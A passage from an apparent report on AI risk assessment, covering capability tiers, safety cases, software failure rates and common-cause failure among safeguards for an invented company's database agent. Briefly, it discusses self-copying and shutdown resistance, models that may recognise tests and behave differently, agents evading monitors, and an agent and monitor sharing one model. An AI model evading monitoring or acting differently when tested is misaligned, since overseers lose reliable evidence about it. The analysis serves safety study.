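| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
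| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

At High, OpenAI requires strong security during development and, in the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

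Every entry in the table describes what a model can do, without including the probability that someone will use it to cause harm. OpenAI considers severity earlier, when it chooses which areas to track. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves out political persuasion because its harms don't fit that definition.

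OpenAI also requires an area to be measurable before tracking it. This condition is odd, because the main attraction of tiers is that they offer protection where measurement fails. A model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, for example, is only a "research category", partly because OpenAI thinks the threat models are not mature enough. Tiers based on capability don't require estimates of how often attacks will happen, but they still depend on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI treats the test results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

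Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help produce novel and far more destructive ones. Both thresholds are also levels of capability, and a model that crosses either one needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI first put its Critical threshold to real use in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, before it was certain, the company applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and paused much of that work until the research systems could meet them. It also promised to extend the framework. OpenAI's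 *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

The threshold had an effect, since OpenAI gave up research time because of a danger it had not yet confirmed. But the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that its planes are safe. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

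### Tiers in European and Californian rules

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, each developer defines its own tiers for each large-scale risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A developer may add estimates of risk. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk, or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a template based mainly on the Code, with a section for estimating when future models will reach the higher tiers.

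OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code. It sets three tiers for each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. In the first two areas, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. A model would reach the highest one if it surpassed the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring could no longer reliably detect attempts to evade control. OpenAI has not set tiers for harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

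The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which instead defines catastrophic risk by harm. As OpenAI applies it, the definition covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" refers to likelihood but doesn't quantify it. The definition determines which risks a developer's published framework has to address, but a risk that meets it does not trigger a particular safeguard.

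An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under California's definition, but far below what OpenAI calls severe harm in its *Preparedness Framework*.

### How a safety case works

Once a tier has determined how much protection a system needs, someone has to show that the system has it. In a safety case, the developer divides the overall claim of safety into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. Clymer and colleagues, who report that six British industries use safety cases, propose six steps for AI. The invented company could follow them like this:

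1. Define the system and the decision. The company wants to let the agent work on customer records for one year.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, such as the permanent loss of records.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that employees will not give the agent an administrator's credentials.
4. Divide the system into parts that are easier to analyse, such as the agent with its permission check, and the backup service.
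5. Argue that no part is likely to cause the unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue the same for combinations of parts.

The repeated deletions after a billing error belong in the last step, because they involve the billing system, the agent and the expiring backup. If the company's engineers had thought of these deletions, they would have had to change the design to finish the safety argument.

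Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that can support these claims. The simplest is inability, meaning that the AI could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting. Testers list ways to cause the outcome, design tasks that anyone using those methods would have to master, and show that the model fails the tasks even after training on them. The weak point is the list, because the testers have to be about as inventive as the people who might misuse the model.

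When a model becomes too capable for that argument, developers can argue from control, meaning that safeguards would stop the model from causing the outcome even if it or its users tried. They can also argue from trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. Trustworthiness is harder to support because millions of users may enter rare inputs that testing missed. For very advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues foresee deference, in which people rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

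Capability thresholds mark where an argument from inability stops working. On OpenAI's account, a model below the High threshold is safe because of its own limitations. Above it, the developer needs an argument about safeguards or behaviour instead.

Safety cases still involve probabilities. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers show that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period is below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent, although quantifying the individual claims is optional. If a case depends on ten independent claims and reviewers are 99 per cent sure of each, they can be only about 90 per cent sure of the conclusion. To be 99.9 per cent sure, they would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of every claim.

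Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case is a poor way to discover dangers, because its writers look for evidence to support a claim instead of trying to trace every path to harm. Writers also often replace a claim they cannot test with one they can. The company would like to claim that its monitor detects harmful deletions, but it can only show that the monitor detected the deletions staff staged. Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

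Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar. They want reviewers to consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. A risk case would help make reviews less one-sided, provided its writers have the same access to the system as its developers.

By November 2026, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet these standards.

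### Fixed requirements and probabilities in five industries

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines fixed requirements for the worst events with probabilities for the rest.

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand set accidents, such as a break in the cooling system together with the worst single failure of a safety system | PRA of thousands of possible accidents |
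| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | A matrix of likelihood and severity for other hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely regardless of how likely an attack is | Simulated losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must withstand set crises, such as a severe recession | Estimates of losses on the worst trading days |
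| Submarines | Evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

In nuclear power, engineers check fixed requirements against a short list of accidents. They assume that each accident happens in bad conditions, regardless of how likely it is, and the plant passes or fails depending on whether, for example, they calculate that the fuel stays below a set temperature. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) then covers the many combinations of failures that the list leaves out.

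The US Navy has the strictest standard for evidence. Its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, accepts only what someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. It does not use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to certify a submarine, because nobody can verify the resulting probabilities.

Companies use severity scores to decide which software flaws to repair first, but a score doesn't guarantee anything, so cybersecurity hardly supports the claim that every industry has firm guarantees against the worst events. The other four industries do have requirements that a system can fail, and these apply to specified events.

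Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs the same combination. They argue that some harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is. None of the five industries meets that standard. In aviation, for example, an aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still lose both, and the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours.

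Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that developers cannot yet offer even the ordinary kind of guarantee. Nuclear engineers can choose a short list of accidents because they know the reactor's physics. A general-purpose AI model has too many possible uses for such a list, it may find ways around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. The researchers therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, developers can adopt aviation's severity tiers, but they cannot provide the evidence that aviation engineers would expect for the highest tier.

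### Residual risk

Rogero draws a harsher conclusion from the same gap. He writes that companies in a mature industry do not begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. They tell decision-makers how large the risk would be if they did nothing, what they propose to do about it, and how much risk would remain afterwards (the residual risk). In December 2025, he knew of no major AI developer that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

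He gives some figures for comparison. The highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a space mission. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was greater than three in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

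Rogero thinks the true likelihood is much higher, but he uses the survey to place the risk on a matrix. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in research by another factor of 10. Cutting the survey's 5 per cent by a factor of 1,000 would still leave 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit. Rogero concedes that the comparison is rough. The survey covers the whole field of AI with no time limit, while a refinery's limit applies to one source for one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI.

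His demand for a residual risk does not depend on the survey, however, and it exposes the main weakness of tiers based on capability. Suppose two developers each have a model at OpenAI's High level. One developer's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts at misuse, and the other's stop 50 per cent. If the attempts are otherwise alike, the second model leaves 50 times as much risk as the first, but both are in the same tier.

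OpenAI's documents address this by treating the tier as only the start of the work. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must then write a report that matches each path to severe harm with safeguards, describes how well they work, and assesses the residual risk. In its later framework, OpenAI adds that it considers the scale and probability of harm, leaves a safety margin, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. It also records conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

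This responds to the criticism that developers ignore residual risk, but people outside the company cannot tell from it how large that risk is. OpenAI has not defined "acceptable" numerically, whereas INSAG published its limit for core damage, so a regulator can compare a reactor's PRA with it.

The protection required at each tier can also change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This makes the required protection depend on what competitors do as well as on how bad the outcome could be, although a safeguard does achieve less when criminals can use another model. In aviation, by contrast, Level A software has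 to meet its 71 objectives even if another manufacturer's does not.

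## Can software failure be given a rate?

Analysts who estimate risk stage by stage need a failure probability for every barrier, including software, so they have to assume that software failure can be given at least a rough rate. Leveson and those who share her view reply that a program such as MCAS always does what its designers specified, so analysts should look for the conditions in which its commands are unsafe instead of counting failures. Supporters of severity tiers mostly decline to give a number and instead prescribe how carefully developers must build the software.

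The answer depends on how small a rate someone wants to claim and on how closely the tests resemble real use.

### Random and systematic failure

A pump fails at random because its parts wear, corrode or break. Identical pumps fail at different times, and an engineer can measure a failure rate by observing enough of them. Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program's faults are present from the start, so in one sense the program is either correct or incorrect. Its failures are systematic, meaning that an input that triggers a fault will trigger it again under the same conditions.

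The randomness comes from which inputs the software receives. Suppose the invented company's permission check has a fault that lets through any action on a database whose name is longer than 30 characters. If one unauthorised action in 1,000 involves such a name, the check fails because of this fault on one demand in 1,000. If the company then renames its databases so that one unauthorised action in five involves a long name, the check fails on one demand in five, even though its code is unchanged.

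Engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Let q(x) be the share of demands that consist of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure on demand is then:

p = Σ q(x) f(x)

The programmers determine f and the users determine q, so the failure rate depends on both the program and how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

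They also explain why programmers can't rely on safety margins the way structural engineers do. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will carry the normal load too. In software, a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output, so a program that passes a difficult test may still fail an easy one.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an assessor draws n inputs at random from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance:

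(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To claim a given failure probability, the assessor therefore needs about three divided by that probability in clean trials.

| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time, at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 20 demands | 60 | 1 minute |
| Fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| Fails at most once in a million demands | 3 million | 5 weeks |
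| Fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours of operation | About 340,000 years, in real time |

If the program fails once during the trials, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The 95 per cent means that a program worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that a program that has passed is better than the bound, which also depends on how probable that was before the test.

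The formula assumes that the trials are representative and independent. A thousand tests of an AI agent that only reword ten tasks are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

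### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight computers whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, or one in ten billion per hour. A single computer that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. If 10,000 such computers were tested in parallel, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average to appear.

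Programmers normally repair each fault they find, so Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from past repairs to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. They fitted a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input had dropped from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six recorded stages. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the last fault programmers had to remove to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

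Their calculation has an exception that is useful for barriers. A program that acts rarely is much easier to test for a given failure rate per hour. A flight computer receives about ten inputs a second, so it must handle an enormous number of them without failing. If a program received one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years. But testers must also decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

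Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead an observer to expect. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, after t₀ hours without failure:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of running for another ten hours without failing, but only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

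Repairs soon bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

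A developer's good record doesn't close the gap either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are.

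They still thought it unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical requirement when everything around it has one. A limit of one failure per billion hours is hardly excessive, since it leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They preferred to design the larger system so that it does not need such reliable software.

By contrast, the aviation industry's software standard, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical requirement because the available methods did not yield trustworthy enough results. IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels, falls in between. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at the top level but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

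Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where it can, a developer who merely follows a standard without quantifying reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know more than the observer in that formula. They may have proved parts of the code correct or seen similar programs run for years. To use this knowledge, they need a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, chosen before testing, but few people can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part the evidence supports, and the method fills in the rest in the least favourable way.

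Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to autonomous vehicles. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some larger value p. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

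The formula assumes that a good program is only as good as ε, and that a bad one is only slightly worse than p, where a test is least likely to expose it.

The invented company might want to be 95 per cent confident that a fault defeats its permission check no more than once in 10,000 demands. If its engineers were already 90 per cent confident that the figure was no more than once in 100,000, they would need about 8,300 clean trials instead of the 30,000 in the table. If they were only 50 per cent confident of that, they would need about 32,700, so the weaker prior evidence would save no testing.

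Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong evidence could come from the simpler parts of a system. An autonomous vehicle relies on machine learning to drive, but a much simpler program may be able to bring it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that program by conventional means. The company's permission check is likewise a short program that someone can inspect line by line, which nobody can do with the neural network it uses as an agent.

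A prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, began with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to conclude that the program has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 correctly. They then kept only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges, and assumed the worst case within each range. The same conclusion then required between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure, depending on where they set the ranges. The finer details of the uniform prior, which no evidence supported, had reduced the required testing by a factor of eight to ten.

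Prior evidence lets assessors claim more, but only up to a limit. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to claim a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins.

### Digital control systems in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers need a failure probability for the fault tree when software, rather than a set of relays, shuts down the reactor. One solution is to limit how reliable analysts may assume the software is. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide from Britain's nuclear inspectors that barred analysts from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can demonstrate that level with 30,000 trials without a failure. If the plant needs a failure probability of one in a million, its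 designers must add a separate safety system, however reliable the programmers believe their code is.

Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory do calculate a probability of software failure. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that bases this probability on how people developed the software. The analyst lists the tasks in each phase of development, estimates the probability of human error in each task, and rates the quality of the reviews that should have caught the errors. The tool combines these in a Bayesian network. A related tool links types of software defect to the unsafe commands in STPA, so the laboratory has connected Leveson's categories to a PRA.

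This gives analysts a number before the software has run for long, and it shows which reviews matter most. But it is evidence about a process, so Littlewood and Strigini's objection to such evidence still applies. Shorthill and colleagues describe their results as demonstrations of the method that are based on limited design and testing information and do not fully reflect any real control system.

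Engineers in the industry mostly want to avoid relying on such a number for AI. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, while AI engineers may talk about a language model that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time. The gap is a factor of 60,000. He sees more promise in small machine-learning controllers, such as one that successfully regulated the level of a tank in the chemical industry. If engineers limit such a controller's inputs and outputs, they can test it for exactly that use. The safety claim then rests on conventional backup systems that handle the controller's failures, not on the AI.

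### Failure rates for AI models

A tester can measure an AI model's failure rate in the same way as any other program's. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so f(x) can be any probability from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. The formula for p and the bound of 3/n still hold. If the invented company gives its agent 3,000 tasks drawn at random from last year's work and finds no wrong deletions, it can claim a rate below about one in 1,000 for that kind of work.

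Pan and colleagues recommend repeating each task and reporting how often every repeat succeeds. One agent might fail at random on 1 per cent of attempts at any task, while another always fails on the same 1 per cent of tasks. Both have the same average failure rate. But if testers run each task ten times, the first agent succeeds all ten times on only about 90 per cent of tasks, while the second does on 99 per cent. The second agent's failures are systematic, so the company can look for what the failed tasks have in common and assign such tasks to a person.

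Testers must agree on what a failure is before they count failures. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a decision to stop and ask a human as a success. A team that looked only at completed tasks would get a different rate for the same agent. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, identifies the lack of a specification as a general problem with AI. Without a specification, testers have no clear standard for deciding which behaviour is wrong.

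A rate measured before release may also stop applying afterwards, most obviously because developers keep changing the system. Pan and colleagues therefore want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or policy changes. If the company's agent carries out a million tasks a year and its model is replaced every two months, each version completes about 167,000 tasks. Even if none failed, those tasks could support only a claimed failure rate of about one in 56,000, and by then the company would be replacing that version. Zhao and colleagues show how to carry some evidence over to a new version, but assessors need grounds for believing that the two versions' failure rates are related. For systems that keep learning during use, Adelard considers a safety demonstration infeasible in most cases, because it would have to cover every change the system could make to itself.

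Users change their habits too. Suppose the agent fails on one routine task in 10,000 and on one database migration in 100. If migrations are 1 per cent of its work, it fails about twice in 10,000 tasks. If employees come to trust it more and migrations rise to 10 per cent, it fails about 11 times in 10,000. The company can correct for this only if it has measured the failure rate for each kind of task, not just the average.

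Attackers are harder to account for because they do not choose inputs at random. An attacker who knows about a weakness will trigger it in every request, even if ordinary users would encounter it only once in ten million. Pan and colleagues recommend searching for such weaknesses with hostile inputs, as a form of accelerated testing. The search can reveal how a system fails and whether its safeguards respond, but the share of hostile tests that succeed is not the system's failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose unusual inputs.

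A model may also be able to recognise a test. If it behaves more carefully when the databases look artificial, the tests measure only its behaviour with artificial databases. More of the same tests would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to actual use. Pumps do not have this problem, and the 3/n formula does not account for it. The company can reduce the problem by testing the agent on copies of real work and comparing the results with logs from actual use, although a capable model might still notice a difference.

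### Exposure and the autonomous-vehicle case

Logs from actual use avoid some of these difficulties if they include exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues show why with autonomous vehicles on public roads in California. Companies testing there report their mileage and each disengagement, when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements.

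| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, not clearly different from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, not clearly different from zero |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its vehicles had driven about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times the rate.

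To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as:

expected number = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's initial rate and β is the monthly trend. A simple version of this model assumes that disengagements occur independently. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under that assumption, and Pony AI's about three times as much, perhaps because of changes in routes or vehicles. Waymo seemed to improve slightly until Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to account for the extra variation. They concluded that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

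Disengagement rates are real failure rates for AI systems, but they cover a mild kind of failure. A disengagement is not a crash, and a vehicle can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements. Their example of a likely safety target is one death in ten billion miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a death to show it had met that target, and Waymo had driven a little over 20 million when they wrote.

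For AI agents, the corresponding exposure would be hours of work or the number of times an agent uses a tool. Pan and colleagues find that no public collection of agent failures records this exposure over time, along with the software version and conditions of use. Companies that run agents could keep such records now.

### Which rates hold up

The numbers in the invented company's event tree are modest enough to defend if the company collects the right data. It can count 20 unauthorised actions in a million tasks from its logs, which is compatible with a true frequency of between about 12 and 31 a year. With 1,000 staged actions, it can estimate the permission check's 5 per cent failure probability to within about one and a half percentage points. The agent must have administrator's credentials in these staged actions as often as it does in normal use, because the failure rate depends on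 employees' habits as well as on code. If the monitor is a language model, its 10 per cent figure applies only until the next update.

The company could not defend a rate of one in a million for a language model, because the model or its work would change before testing could support that figure. It also could not treat attacks as random inputs, or measure how often an agent deliberately evades a monitor. An analyst may still assign a probability to such events, as Murray and colleagues' experts did for cyberattacks. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, that number expresses a degree of confidence, not a frequency, so nobody should present it as a test result.

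Leveson's objection is strongest where the specification is wrong, as it was for the Mars lander. Testers who judge a program only against its specification will then count dangerous behaviour as a success. They can include such behaviour in the rate if they define failure by the program's effect on the whole system, but they first have to think of the behaviour.

Supporters of tiers are right that testing one program cannot establish the failure rate for rare and severe outcomes. The remaining option is to combine modest claims about several barriers. Showing that a barrier fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure. Two such barriers would together fail at most once in a million demands, but only if their failures are independent.

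## Does software provide separate barriers?

Testing each barrier separately can't show that their failures are independent. If the invented company stages 3,000 unauthorised actions against its permission check and another 3,000 against its monitor, it learns how often each one fails, but not how often both would fail on the same action. Analysts who estimate risk stage by stage need that joint rate, and they usually get it by multiplying the separate rates. Leveson doubts that the parts of a software system operate independently enough for this. Her doubt also matters to supporters of severity tiers, because a safety case in which several safeguards back one another up assumes the same independence.

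### What software barriers share

A nuclear plant's second pump can take over when the first wears out, but a second copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the original. Even barriers that look quite different on a diagram can have a lot in common. In the invented company, they might share:

- **Code.** The permission check and the monitor use the same library to work out which database a command affects. If the library misreads an unusual command, both barriers get it wrong.
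- **A model.** The agent and the monitor run on the same language model. If the model tends to produce a certain harmful command, it may also tend to rate that command as harmless.
- **Data.** The check, the monitor and the employee's screen all take their labels from one inventory of systems.
- **Credentials.** An administrator's account gets the agent past the check and also lets it change the monitor's settings.

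A software barrier also tends to work on some inputs and fail on others. The monitor's 10 per cent failure probability is an average, and the monitor may catch nearly every mass deletion but miss nearly every gradual change to individual records. The event tree has a single branch for the monitor's failure, but the frequency of serious harm depends on whether the actions that get past the permission check are mostly the kind the monitor misses.

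One software update can change several barriers at once, whereas a plant operator would not replace every pump and valve overnight. If the company moves the agent and the monitor to a new version of their model on the same night, their failure rates may change, and so may the overlap between their failures.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers what happens when one family of AI models writes software, defends it and tests it for flaws. These roles can share training data, a model family, a training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying from a second vendor removes only some of this overlap, since vendors often train on the same public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the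 same mistakes.

The usual test of independence would miss a shared model. The test, set out in IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, is whether the checkers are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Attackers can also look for a weakness that several barriers share and defeat them all with one method.

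### A common cause in the event tree

In the original agent example, the permission check fails on 5 per cent of demands, the monitor on 10 per cent and the employee on 20 per cent, and serious harm happens 0.02 times a year. Suppose the company's inventory wrongly lists some live databases as test copies, and one unauthorised action in 200 affects one of these databases. The permission check allows any action on a test copy, the monitor ignores it, and the employee sees the word "test" on the screen and does not investigate. The wrong label defeats all three barriers, so it is a common-cause failure, with a probability *c* of 0.005.

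Each barrier's measured failure probability already includes these cases, so the analyst has to take them out before multiplying the rest. If a barrier fails with total probability *q*, the chance that it fails for a reason of its own, when the shared cause is absent, is:

r = (q − c) / (1 − c)

For the three barriers, this gives 0.0452, 0.0955 and 0.1960. An unauthorised action leads to serious harm if the shared cause is present, or if it is absent and all three barriers fail separately:

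P(serious harm) = c + (1 − c) r₁ r₂ r₃ = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00085 ≈ 0.0058

With 20 unauthorised actions a year, serious harm happens about 0.12 times a year, or once every nine years instead of once every 50. Each barrier is as reliable as before, so testing any one of them alone would give the same result.

Analysts often express a common cause as a share of a component's failures, because they can borrow a typical share from similar equipment. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to groups of AI agents by taking a share of the most reliable agent's failures. The company's most reliable barrier is the permission check, and the shared cause accounts for a tenth of its failures. The table shows the results for other shares.

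| Share of the check's failures due to the shared cause | Probability of the shared cause | Serious harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 1 |

In the last row, the monitor and the employee fail every time the permission check does, so they add no protection.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the monitor's failure probability halved the frequency of serious harm when there was no shared cause, but with one, halving the monitor's separate failures reduces serious harm only from 0.117 to 0.108 times a year. Correcting half of the wrong labels would reduce it to about 0.067. A fourth barrier that fails on 10 per cent of demands would make serious harm ten times rarer if it shared nothing with the others, but if it used the same inventory, serious harm would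 still happen about 0.10 times a year.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Barriers can fail together even if they share no component. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee considered teams that write the same program without communicating. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. The average of θ(x) over the inputs in use is *p*, the failure probability of a typical version.

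On any particular input, the teams' lack of contact does make their failures independent, so two versions both fail with probability θ(x)². The average of this over all inputs is:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that two versions fail together is greater than p², no matter how carefully the developers keep the teams apart.

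Suppose that each version has a 50 per cent chance of failing on each of the hardest 2 per cent of inputs and never fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Two versions fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5 per cent of all inputs, which is fifty times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing instead of 1 per cent.

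The same reasoning applies to barriers in sequence. For example, the company's monitor reviews only the actions that were too hard for the permission check to catch.

Software designers sometimes run three versions and use the answer that at least two agree on. A voting system of this kind differs from the company's barriers, since any one barrier can stop the harm, whereas a single correct version can lose the vote. If each version fails on an input with probability θ, and any two that fail defeat the vote, the vote fails with probability:

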